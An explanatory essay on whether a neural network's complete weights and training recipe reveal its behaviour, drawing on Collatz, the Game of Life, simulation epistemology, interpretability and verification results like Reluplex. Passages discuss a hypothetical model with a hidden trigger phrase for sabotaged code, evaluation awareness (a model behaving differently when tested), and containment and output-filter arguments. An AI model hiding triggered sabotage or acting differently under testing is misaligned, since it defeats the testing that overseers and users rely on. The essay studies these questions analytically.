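# Whether knowing an AI system's rules is enough to know the system, or whether observed behaviour adds knowledge

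## What counts as knowing a system's rules and knowing its behaviour

People in AI safety, computer science and the philosophy of science ask whether knowing the rules of a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, is enough to know the network. A trained network is a computer file. Anyone who has the file can copy it, read every number in it and rerun it as often as they like, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. Yet the companies that build these networks still rely mostly on trying them to find out what they do. On one view, this only reflects a lack of effort or cleverness, since everything the network will ever do already follows from the file. On another, watching the network gives people knowledge they could not get from the file alone. Which view looks right depends a lot on what someone means by "the rules" and which facts about behaviour they want to know.

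### What a neural network is

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by repeatedly multiplying, adding and applying simple fixed operations. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate results, called activations, change with the input. A forward pass is one complete run from input to output.

A very small network, with six weights, can illustrate all of this. It computes the distance between two numbers, a and b. One unit multiplies a by 1 and b by −1 and adds the results, which gives a − b. Another unit uses the weights −1 and 1, which gives b − a. Each unit then replaces a negative result with zero, and the output adds the two units together, each with a weight of 1. When the inputs are 7 and 3, the units first get 4 and −4, so their activations are 4 and 0 and the output is 4. When the inputs are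 3 and 7, the output is also 4.

An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel as input and produces a score for each category. A language model takes text, which software first splits into fragments and converts to numbers. A forward pass then produces a probability for every possible next fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Training sets the weights of a real network; nobody chooses them by hand. It starts from random weights, compares the network's output with an example of the correct output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

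### Three things "the rules" can mean

"The rules" might mean the training recipe, which is the code, data and procedure developers use to train the network. They might mean the program, which is the trained network's architecture (the layout of its units and connections) and all its weights. Or they might mean a stated algorithm, which is a short description of what the network computes that a person can follow and reason with.

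For the toy network, the recipe would be something like "show it pairs of numbers with their distances and correct its mistakes". The program is the wiring and the six weights. The stated algorithm is "subtract, then drop the minus sign". Because there are only six weights, a patient reader can work out the stated algorithm from the program in about a minute.

In real neural networks, the gap between knowing the rules and understanding the behaviour is very large. The best-known statement of this is *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019). Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students can come to understand this code in a course. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Researchers have all the weights and can compute any activation, so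 in that sense they have a complete description of the network. But Lillicrap and Kording write that neither they nor anyone they know can say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is about compression. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for the board game Go, where any small set leaves out much of what a strong player uses. They think networks that recognise images are more like Go. Researchers at the time could not readily shrink a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand the shrunken versions either. They attribute this to the complexity of the world the network learned from. For example, balloons are made of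 rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A system that recognises balloons has to store facts like these, and no simple formula can generate them.

The figure of 100 lines understates the length of the recipe, because it covers only the network and the way it learns. The recipe also includes the data, and Lillicrap and Kording concede that a person would not understand all the images and labels just by hearing them read out. So the part of the recipe that people understand produces a working program only when combined with a very large part that they don't. The recipe also doesn't include the weights. Someone has to run the training to get them, and a different random start will lead to different weights.

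Their pessimism about stated algorithms is also a conjecture, argued from examples, and they allow that people may one day understand an ImageNet network. Researchers have since worked out the algorithms inside some small networks. The more practical remark, that the recipe is more useful than the weights to someone who wants to alter a system or build the next one, seems to hold up well. The weights are presumably more useful to someone who wants to know what a particular network will do when a hospital switches it on, because one recipe can yield many different networks.

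### Looking inside and watching from outside

Interpretability is the study of a network's internal computation by reading its weights and activations or intervening on them. A common intervention is ablation, which means disabling or replacing a component to see how the output changes. Behavioural evaluation means giving a system inputs and recording its outputs without looking inside. Barez and colleagues reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that both examines the internals and supports its claims with interventions, because finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it.

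A separate distinction is between deduction, which goes from rules to what must follow from them, and induction, which goes from observed cases to unobserved ones. Anyone who reads the six weights above can deduce that the toy network outputs 0 whenever its two inputs are equal, which covers infinitely many pairs. Anyone who tries fifty equal pairs, gets 0 each time and expects 0 on the next is relying on induction. A researcher who ablates a component on a few hundred inputs and concludes that it always does the same job is also generalising from instances, so interpretability cannot simply be matched with deduction and behavioural evaluation with induction.

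Induction is weakest when new cases are unlike the old ones. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution, and inputs from a different one are called out-of-distribution. Suppose the toy network's trainer used only pairs in which the first number was larger. A network with only the a − b unit would then fit every example perfectly, and no test on such pairs could distinguish it from the full network. But given 3 and 7, the full network outputs 4 while the reduced one outputs 0. Barez and colleagues raise the same concern about large models in their survey, where they note that two models can behave identically on a test while one relies on a brittle shortcut.

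### What it does here, how often, and whether ever

"Knowing the behaviour" is just as loose a phrase. It could mean knowing what a language model will reply to one particular prompt, how often it gives a wrong dose when people ask about medicines, or whether any prompt at all would get it to write sabotaged code. These questions differ greatly in difficulty, and they are easier to tell apart using a one-line rule from arithmetic than using a network.

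The Collatz procedure starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. It then repeats this with each result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. The program and the stated algorithm are the same thing. There are no weights to interpret and a child can follow every step, so missing or unreadable rules cannot explain whatever people don't know about the procedure.

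It is easy to find out what happens from a given starting number. From 27, the sequence takes 111 steps to reach 1 and climbs as high as 9,232. The neighbouring numbers 26 and 28 take only 10 and 18 steps, so knowing about them would not have helped, but a patient person can work out the answer for 27 by hand in one sitting. It is hard to say whether that person has deduced the answer from the rule or observed the rule at work, because the arithmetic is the same. Elsenhans, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, describes an algorithm that can follow the sequence on a standard PC even from a starting number with a billion digits.

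Running the rule on a random sample of starting numbers can show how often something happens, as an average or a share. The range of starting numbers has to be specified first, because it changes the answer. The first ten take 6.7 steps on average, and the first thirty take 14.7. Sampling can also miss rare cases without any sign that it has. A random sample of ten from the first thirty starting numbers will leave out the rare case, 27, two times in three. The average will then typically be around 11, and none of the ten sequences will go above 160.

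Deduction can sometimes address this kind of question too. A September 2026 manuscript by Lech Mazur on ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on open problems, claims that, below any large enough limit, at least a fixed share of starts reach 1 in no more steps than 10.46 times the natural logarithm of the start. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has accepted the formal version, though outside review is still open. No sample could establish a claim about every limit, however high. But the share may be tiny, and the result does not cover the other starts, which include 27 because it takes more than the 34 steps the bound would allow.

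Nobody knows whether any starting number fails to reach 1. *Improved verification limit for the convergence of the Collatz conjecture* (Barina, 2025) reports that every start below 2⁷¹ reaches 1. The check ran on several European supercomputers and took 12,395 years of processor time and another 159 years on graphics chips. Barina's online tally, *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem*, listed the limit as 2075 × 2⁶⁰, or about 2.39 × 10²¹, on 7 November 2026. The limit has risen from about 29 million in 1973, but the conjecture remains unproved. Barina quotes the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias, who called it "completely out of reach of present-day mathematics".

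The Collatz checks make a counterexample less likely, and together with some rough probabilistic arguments they support the conjecture. But no number of confirmed cases can prove a conjecture like this, though one counterexample can disprove it. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* reports that the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra that had stood for almost 90 years, was disproved in July 2026 by a single formula, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with an AI model and posted on X. By 2021, computers had confirmed the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about where a certain function equals zero, for trillions of zeros, but it was still unproven. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists certified a proof only in 2026, which researchers had found with the help of AI. Running the Collatz rule might not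 even expose a counterexample, because a starting number that climbed for ever would look, at every stage, like one that had not come down yet.

The rule can settle some questions about all cases. Repeated halving takes every power of two to 1, which proves the result for infinitely many starts that no computer will ever run. Barina's check also uses deduction. Any odd number can be written as 2n + 1, and tripling it, adding one and halving gives 3n + 2. So every start of the form 3n + 2, apart from 2, lies on the path of a smaller odd number that the program has already covered. The program can therefore skip a third of all starts.

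Unlike the Collatz problem, a network has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle somebody could try them all. In practice there are far too many. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, there are 10²⁵ different prompts just five fragments long. That is about 4,000 times the number of Collatz starting values that anyone has checked, and each forward pass takes far more arithmetic than a Collatz run.

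Suppose someone has the complete program of a trained network, and perhaps its training recipe. How much can they deduce about what it outputs on a given input, how often it does a certain thing, and whether it ever does it, without running it on the inputs in question? Do they need a stated algorithm first, or can they deduce these things directly from the weights? When they can't deduce the behaviour, how much can they learn by induction from observed outputs, especially about unfamiliar inputs?

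## The argument that complete rules leave nothing to learn, and the replies

On one view, someone with the complete program can deduce everything about the network, so watching it adds nothing. The argument is that a program and an input together fix the output, and that a person can derive any fact fixed by what they already know. It concludes that anyone who knows the program and the input can derive the output and has nothing to learn from seeing it. This report calls it the exhaustion argument because it holds that the rules exhaust what there is to know.

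The claim that program and input fix the output is largely correct if "input" covers everything that goes into a run. A language model can reply differently to the same prompt because the software picks each fragment at random, according to the model's probabilities. But the random numbers usually come from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed formula that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long series of random-looking numbers. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the reply. Rounding causes a smaller problem, because graphics chips may add up the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the tiny differences in the totals sometimes change which fragment is picked. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order, though this usually slows the computation.

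The weak point is the word "can" in the second step. It might mean only that a derivation exists, or that a person could carry one out with the time and machines they have. Neither meaning is strong enough to support the conclusion, because a person who could work out a fact but hasn't done so still has something to learn.

### Following from the rules and being known

Logicians have argued about the same puzzle for decades. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, trace it to a standard way of measuring information, on which a statement carries more information the less probable it is. A statement P with probability Pr(P) carries −log Pr(P) of information. With logarithms to base 2, "the fair coin will land heads" carries one bit, and "the coin will land heads or it won't" carries none, since it is true whatever happens. If a conclusion follows from some premises,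 then "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion" is also true whatever happens, so it carries no information either. On this measure, no valid deduction is informative.

The philosopher Carl Hempel accepted this in 1945. He held that Pythagoras's theorem asserts nothing beyond the axioms of geometry, although it may be "psychologically new" to someone who had not noticed that the axioms contain it. In 1973 Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction". He asked what the point of logic and mathematics would be if deduction gave people no new information in any sense. Michael Dummett objected that, on such a view, anyone who accepted a theory's axioms would know all its theorems, which he called nonsense. The exhaustion argument is much the same view applied to software, with the weights as the axioms.

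A defender of this argument could borrow an idea from Wittgenstein, who thought that consequences look new only because people write their premises in a bad notation. In a good notation, they would see what follows just by looking. Truth tables are such a notation for the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". A truth table lists every combination of true and false for the basic statements, and an inference is valid if the conclusion is true in every row where all the premises are. But the table doubles in length with each extra basic statement. Three statements need 8 rows, and 300 need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

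A shortcut might avoid the need to write out the truth table. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that a method that was always fast would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems that look hard. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, then even in the simplest part of logic, no procedure can always show in a reasonable time that a conclusion is contained in the premises. D'Agostino and Floridi think it would be odd to say that people possess information they have no practical way of getting at.

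D'Agostino and Floridi also explain where the new knowledge comes from. Suppose Ana knows that a parcel came by van or by train, that every van stops in Leeds, and that every train does too. To conclude that the parcel went through Leeds, she supposes first that it came by van and then that it came by train, and sees that it went through Leeds either way. Neither supposition is part of what she knows. Harder inferences need suppositions inside other suppositions, so the number of cases multiplies. D'Agostino and Floridi grade deductions by how deeply the suppositions have to nest, and treat only those that need none as uninformative. A later paper, *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013), describes deduction on this view as "an informative, albeit non-empirical, activity".

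This seems enough to refute the claim that a person who has the weights already knows what the network does. A defender can still say that an ideal reasoner with unlimited time would know, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a network learns little from that. Still, this doesn't show that anyone needs to observe the network, since they may only need to deduce for longer. For a single prompt, a computer can do the deduction easily, because a forward pass is a fixed number of multiplications and additions. The exploding table is a better comparison for questions about all inputs at once, such as whether any prompt would get a model to write sabotaged code.

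### Patterns that the rule does not display

Another reply is that a person can see both the rule and its output and still miss something true and useful about them. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His examples are small pictures made of 900 black or white dots, each of which takes 900 bits to list dot by dot. A picture of five black bars with a few stray dots needs fewer bits, because it can be described as "ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions". As the number of stray dots increases, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no shorter than the full list, and then the bars are no longer a pattern in the picture.

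He then turns to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A single rule updates every cell at each step. A cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. This rule is the entire physics of the world, and none of it is hidden. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough arrangement of cells can act as a general-purpose computer, so some arrangement plays chess. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide if each cell were a millimetre across.

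Suppose two people are looking at that screen. One knows only the rule, and can predict the next chess move by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The other has realised that the program is playing chess, and can work out a good move in their head. The second prediction is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine, but it takes far less computation. The person who knows only the rule also wouldn't know that there was a game to predict. In the vocabulary used for networks, the first person has the program and the second has something closer to a stated algorithm.

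Dennett's case shows that people can know the whole rule and still have a lot to learn, but it doesn't quite show that they have to learn it by watching. The chess player is there in the starting arrangement, and a patient engineer might recognise the player's parts without running the arrangement. The observer needs the idea that it might be a chess player, and watching is one way to get that idea.

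Bedau (1997) uses the same game to make a stronger claim in *Weak Emergence*. He calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the small-scale rules and the external conditions, but only by simulation. External conditions include the starting state, anything that enters from outside and any chance events. His example is the R pentomino, a group of five cells that grows into a changing pattern and sends out gliders, which are small shapes that travel across the grid. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells.

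Bedau also asks how often a random starting arrangement quickly produces a glider. He can answer for some arrangements without running them, since an empty grid never produces one, but for most he can't. He therefore proposes running many random grids and recording the share that quickly produce one. The result is a small statistical law about a world whose basic rule everyone knows, and Bedau writes that observation is generally the only way to discover such laws.

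Researchers have gone beyond counting and used control runs and an intervention to study a model whose rules were all explicit. Norman Packard built a simulated world in which agents look for food, reproduce and pass on mutated genes. In earlier runs with fixed mutation rates, Bedau and his co-workers had found that populations did best when the rate was just below a transition between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. They guessed that mutation rates would evolve towards this region, and gave each agent a gene that set its mutation rate. Natural selection did drive the rates down into that region. In control runs without selection on those genes, the rates wandered. In another run, the researchers scrambled every agent's behavioural genes at step 333,333. The mutation rates rose sharply, then fell back as the population readapted.

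Bedau means the word "only" in his definition literally, so even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to simulate. That requires computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can find a process's outcome faster than by carrying out its steps. The R pentomino is assumed to have this property, as the phrase "as far as anyone knows" indicates. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain argues that a property people can't derive without simulation counts as weakly emergent only if it can also be compressed, which adds something like Dennett's test to Bedau's.

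By this standard, the six-weight toy network has no interesting emergent behaviour, because people can work out what it does without running it. Large language models may have plenty, but nobody can tell from their size alone. Each time researchers extract an explicit, working algorithm from part of a model, they show that the corresponding behaviour could be derived without simulation.

### Whether running a program is observation

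Defenders of the exhaustion argument have a good reply, which is that people who learn about the R pentomino by running the rule still get everything they learn from the rule. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, defend this view of computer simulations in general. They recognise two ways for a simulation or an experiment to produce knowledge, discovery and inference. Discovery depends on contact with the world, as when Robert Millikan measured the charge of an electron by suspending charged oil drops in an electric field. Inference transforms what people already know, and they class simulation as inference made of a huge number of very small steps.

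Beisbart and Norton choose the case that looks worst for their view, simulation that uses random numbers. To estimate π/4, which is about 0.7854, their program averages √(1 − r²) over many random values of r between 0 and 1. In one series, 100 values gave 0.816, 1,000 gave 0.796 and 10,000 gave 0.785. The whole procedure is arithmetic, because a fixed formula generated all the random numbers. It looks like taking measurements because nobody knows the next number in advance, but Beisbart and Norton point out that if an unknown outcome were enough to make something an experiment, finding the square root of 234,398 would be one too.

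Defenders of the argument also think it doesn't matter that no human could follow all the steps from the rules to the behaviour. Thomas Hales used a computer to solve about 100,000 optimisation problems in his proof of a conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof and could not confirm all of it, but it was still an argument from premises to a conclusion.

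If Beisbart and Norton are right, a computer running a language model on a prompt is carrying out a deduction from the weights and the prompt. For any single run, there is then no sharp line between deriving behaviour and observing it, just as there was none for the person following the Collatz rule from 27. This saves the exhaustion argument but leaves it much weaker. A developer who tries a thousand prompts now counts as deriving consequences from the rules, so the argument gives no reason to prefer reading the weights to behavioural evaluation, which is itself a way of using the weights.

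Even so, testing remains partly empirical, because the developer reads the result of the deduction from a screen instead of carrying it out. They have to trust that the machine worked and that somebody loaded the right version of the file. *Why computer simulations are not inferences* makes a similar point against Beisbart and Norton. It accepts that simulations follow the logic of valid arguments, but denies that they give people knowledge in the way arguments do. It calls simulations "surrogate experiments", which researchers knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of system.

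That description suits a weather simulation, where the computer stands in for the atmosphere, better than it suits AI testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes simulation as a way to make inferences about a target system being modelled. A company testing a language model normally runs the same weights that its customers will use, so it is testing the target itself rather than a model of it, although the surrounding software and prompts may differ.

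The other empirical part is generalising from the prompts someone has tried to those nobody has. Beisbart and Norton's "inference" includes strong inductive inference as well as deduction, and even for π/4 they conclude only that the estimate is very probably close. Each test run is a deduction, but generalising from a thousand runs to untried prompts is an induction. Its strength depends on how the tester chose the prompts, not on whether the runs are called "experiments" or "simulations". *Experiments, Simulations, and Epistemic Privilege* (2022) makes a similar point about science more widely, and denies that experiments in general support better inferences than simulations or surprise researchers more.

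### Which inputs the world supplies

The program determines what happens for each input, but even the ideal reasoner could not learn from it which inputs people will send. Bedau's definition allows for this by listing external conditions alongside the rules, and Beisbart and Norton say that a simulation can yield knowledge of the outside world only if someone put such knowledge in.

For a behaviour's frequency, the gap is easy to write down. Let T be the set of inputs that trigger the behaviour, and let p(x) be the probability that the next input is x. Then the frequency f is the sum of the probabilities of the triggering inputs:

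f = Σ p(x), over all x in T.

If an input triggers the behaviour only some of the time, its term is p(x) multiplied by the chance that it does. The program determines T but not p, which depends on the world. For the toy network's output of 0, T is all the pairs of equal numbers. If the inputs are two rolls of a die, six of the 36 equally likely pairs match, so f is 1/6. If they are two coin tosses recorded as 0 or 1, f is 1/2, and neither value can be worked out from the weights alone.

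Suppose a company has worked out that one phrase, and nothing else, makes its model write sabotaged code. The model receives 100 million prompts a day. If one prompt in a million contains the phrase, the model will write sabotaged code 100 times a day. If one in a hundred does, it will do so a million times a day. The weights and the company's explanation of the behaviour are the same in both cases, so the company has to look at its traffic to find out which one it is in.

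Sampling finds the common trigger easily. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a hundred, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about ten cases, and only about one such sample in 23,000 would contain none. If it appears in one prompt in a million, about 999 samples in 1,000 would miss it. So a company that wants to know about the rare trigger before release may do better to study the weights, if it knows how, and then use its records to estimate how often the phrase comes up. These records go out of date, because if somebody posts the phrase on a popular forum, its frequency can change overnight without any change to the program.

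The training recipe helps somewhat, because the training data gives a rough idea of what people write, but people may use the finished system differently. A defender of the exhaustion argument could add the rules of the rest of the world, including everything that determines what users type. That might save the argument in principle, but it would then require knowing more than the AI system's rules.

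The reply also applies only to questions about how often a behaviour occurs. Someone who asks what the model does with one given prompt has already supplied the input. Whether any possible prompt triggers the behaviour depends on whether T is empty, not on how rare its members are.

### Trusting a record without an explanation

If frequencies have to be observed anyway, perhaps a good enough record of a system's behaviour is all anyone needs. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a view like this for computer simulations in 2018, under the name computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Durán and Formanek accept that people may never be able to follow a complicated computation, but argue that people can still be justified in trusting its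 results. They list four kinds of support: checks of the software against mathematics and data, tests of whether results survive changes in the assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

Alex John London made a related argument about medical AI in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still can't fully explain why lithium steadies mood in bipolar disorder. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also misled doctors, so they rely on trials. London concluded that hospitals should not give up diagnostic accuracy just to get an explainable system, and that carefully testing how well a system works matters more than being able to explain it.

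Aspirin is a strong example, but a record only supports trust for cases like those in it. Thalidomide seemed a safe sedative for adults until doctors found in the early 1960s that it caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image classifier, reported by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, that was good at recognising horses partly because it recognised a watermark on the horse photographs in its training set. The test photographs came from the same collection, so the classifier's record would have kept looking excellent until someone tested it on horses without the watermark.

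The size of the record matters too. A model with a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would still pass 10,000 independent tests without a failure about one time in twenty. At 100 million prompts a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures daily, which might be acceptable if the failures were spelling mistakes but not if they were sabotaged code.

Drugs also differ from AI models in ways that make a drug's past record a better guide to its future effects. Aspirin is the same compound it was a century ago, while AI companies replace their models often, and a record for one set of weights doesn't automatically carry over to the next. Unlike a drug, a language model may also show evaluation awareness, recognising that it is being tested and behaving differently as a result.

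A reliabilist can fairly reply to the horse example that Durán and Formanek ask for more than a string of successes, and that a proper robustness test would have included photographs from other sources. But a photograph can be changed in countless ways, and a tester has little reason to think of watermarks until somebody looks into what the classifier is responding to. In practice, a trustworthy record may therefore depend on some knowledge of the mechanism, even if the record is what ultimately justifies trust.

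### Behaviour as evidence about mechanism

Studying a network's insides also depends on studying its behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object to the habit of treating the two as opposites. An ablation already uses behaviour, since its result is a change in the output. Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers should use behaviour much more widely. Researchers can see from it what needs explaining, and the way a model fails on unusual cases can narrow down which algorithm it might be using.

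Budding illustrates the limits of observing behaviour with a network that correctly sorts cats from dogs. The network might be relying on ear shape, pointed for cats and floppy for dogs, or on pupil shape, slit for cats and round for dogs. Ordinary photographs can't show which rule it uses if the features always go together, but a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils could. Even after that test, the tester has only a better description of what the network does. They haven't found the parts that cause the behaviour, so they don't know what to change to fix it.

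Evidence from inside a network also needs checking. Some researchers have trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell whether a statement the model is processing is true. One team described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that existing probes did not generalise well, and argued that information in the activations counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets to address the poor generalisation, and altered the activations to see whether the outputs changed accordingly. Testing the original claim about the model's internals therefore required new inputs and observation of its outputs.

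Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true set of parts. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, re-describe a network's activations as combinations of simpler features. Depending on the settings, they may produce one broad feature or split it into several narrow ones. Many researchers take this to mean that they haven't yet found the right division. Williams and colleagues compare it to biology, where scientists study cells, organs and whole ecosystems without asking which level is the real one. Dennett had allowed for something similar in his example of two people who bet on the same data using different patterns and both get rich.

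This position paper doesn't measure how much behavioural evidence improves an explanation, or the reverse. AI researchers still disagree about how far to rely on interpretability. Accepting several descriptions of one network is also risky, because a researcher could defend almost any description as useful for something. Williams and colleagues propose judging each description by how well it helps people understand causes, predict what the network will do and intervene on it. Whether a description passes therefore depends partly on how the network behaves, including on inputs that the researcher did not use to find the description.

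## Mathematical limits on deriving behaviour from complete rules

Some facts follow from a program's rules even though no general method can work them out. Alan Turing proved this in 1936, and several researchers have used his result to argue that nobody could guarantee what an advanced AI system will do. The mathematics is sound, but it applies to methods that must work for every possible program, and a hospital or company usually wants to know about one particular program. For a single trained network, the main obstacle is how long the deduction would take.

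### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem is to find one procedure that can work out, in a finite time, which will happen for any program and any input. Turing proved that no such procedure exists. If there were one, called H, someone could write a program D that reads the text of another program, uses H to find out whether that program would halt on its own text, and does the opposite. D would loop for ever if H's answer was "halts" and stop if it was "loops". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer about D, so H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H works for every program.

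Running the program settles the question only if it halts. Otherwise the observer keeps waiting, as would happen with a Collatz sequence that grew without bound.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to almost any question about what programs do. His theorem covers every property that depends only on a program's inputs and outputs and that some programs have and others lack, such as never recommending a fatal dose. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind.

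The usual proof reduces the halting problem to a question about behaviour. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the preprint of an article published in 2021, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) do this with a question about whether a program harms people. They take any program T and input I, and build a larger program that runs T on I in isolation and then runs a routine that harms people. The larger program harms people if and only if T halts on I. Anyone who could always tell harmful programs from harmless ones could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

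This doesn't mean that any particular program is impossible to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Turing machines, simplified computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape by following a small table of rules. Among the machines of a given size that eventually halt on a blank tape, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When the preprint came out, the record holder with five states (roughly, five rows in its table) wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines were unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state machine with a computer-checked proof, which showed that the old record was the maximum. But nobody knows whether a six-state machine nicknamed Antihydra halts, which it does only if a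 sequence similar to Collatz's meets a particular condition.

Rice's theorem is also limited to properties that depend only on a program's inputs and outputs. Alfonseca and colleagues state it as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, but a program can check whether a machine has at most 100 states. Fox (2024) bases an objection on this limit in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He imagines a machine that writes a secret on its tape, erases it and then gives a harmless answer. Its outputs match those of a machine that never touched the secret, but anyone watching the tape could read the secret, so he wouldn't call the machine contained. Containment in his sense doesn't depend on inputs and outputs alone, so Rice's theorem doesn't show that it is undecidable.

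The correction is fair but modest. Fox doesn't claim that containment is decidable, and he gives some reasons to suspect that it isn't. He also agrees that if "contained" just means "never produces a harmful output", the conclusion he criticises follows. The exception for structure helps interpretability researchers only a little. They can always check whether a network has a certain connection, but they usually care about the connection because of its effect on the network's behaviour.

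### Checking one fixed network

Some properties that are undecidable for arbitrary programs are decidable for a trained network. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that a forward pass takes a fixed number of steps, so it always halts. If the input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, so a program can run the network on all of them and decide any property that it can check one output at a time.

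An input of 100 bits, only about six fragments of text, can take 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.27 × 10³⁰) different values. A machine that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

A single deduction can cover infinitely many inputs, as it did for the six-weight toy network on equal inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves a result about how hard such deductions are for networks made of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, as the toy network's units do. Given limits on the inputs and outputs, written as linear inequalities, deciding whether any allowed input gives an allowed output is NP-complete. This means that a proposed input is quick to check, here with one forward pass, and that a method that always found answers quickly would also give a fast method for the whole family of problems in Cook's 1971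 result.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can handle a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

If all three terms are 0, y is 0. If one or more are 1, y is exactly 1. The network computes "not x" as 1 − x, then adds up the y values of all n clauses. A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, so the output comes within a tiny margin of n only when every clause is true. Determining whether any input can produce an output that high is the same as solving the puzzle.

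Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. If most computer scientists are right that no algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, then no algorithm can quickly verify every ReLU network, even given all its weights. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training may never produce a network that encodes such a hard problem.

Katz and colleagues also built a verification tool, called Reluplex, and tried it on 45 networks from a prototype system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network had 300 ReLU units. Each unit either passes its value on or outputs zero, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but Reluplex did not have to check most of them. One property was that when another aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" should always stay below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, in about 110 hours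 altogether, and ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time checking that one network never advises a strong turn when the vertical gap is large, a rule that covers a very wide range of inputs. It found an input that broke another rule, which confirmed a fault already seen in simulations.

The successful proofs cover every value in a continuous range, which no sample of inputs could do. The proofs have a small gap because Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers. Later tools can handle far larger networks, though mostly for questions about small changes to a given input. The bigger problem for language models is stating mathematically what is to be proved. Nobody has expressed "writes sabotaged code" as an inequality, the way one can for "the score stays below 1,500".

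Melo and colleagues suggest filtering the network's outputs instead of predicting them. The filter would check each output as it appears and replace any bad one with a harmless default. This works without anyone knowing what the network will do, but somebody still has to write a program that recognises bad outputs.

### Agents that run in a loop

An AI agent is a language model that software runs repeatedly, letting it use tools and keep notes between runs. The notes can serve as a Turing machine's tape. Dale Schuurmans reported in 2023 that an unmodified language model, connected to an external memory, could carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. An agent that can write and execute code can run any program more directly.

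Suppose a user asks an agent to search for a positive whole number, other than 1, 2 or 4, whose Collatz sequence returns to that number, and to delete a folder if it finds one. If the agent always follows instructions and keeps searching until it finds one, whether it will ever delete the folder is an open problem in mathematics, and understanding every weight in the model would not help anyone solve it.

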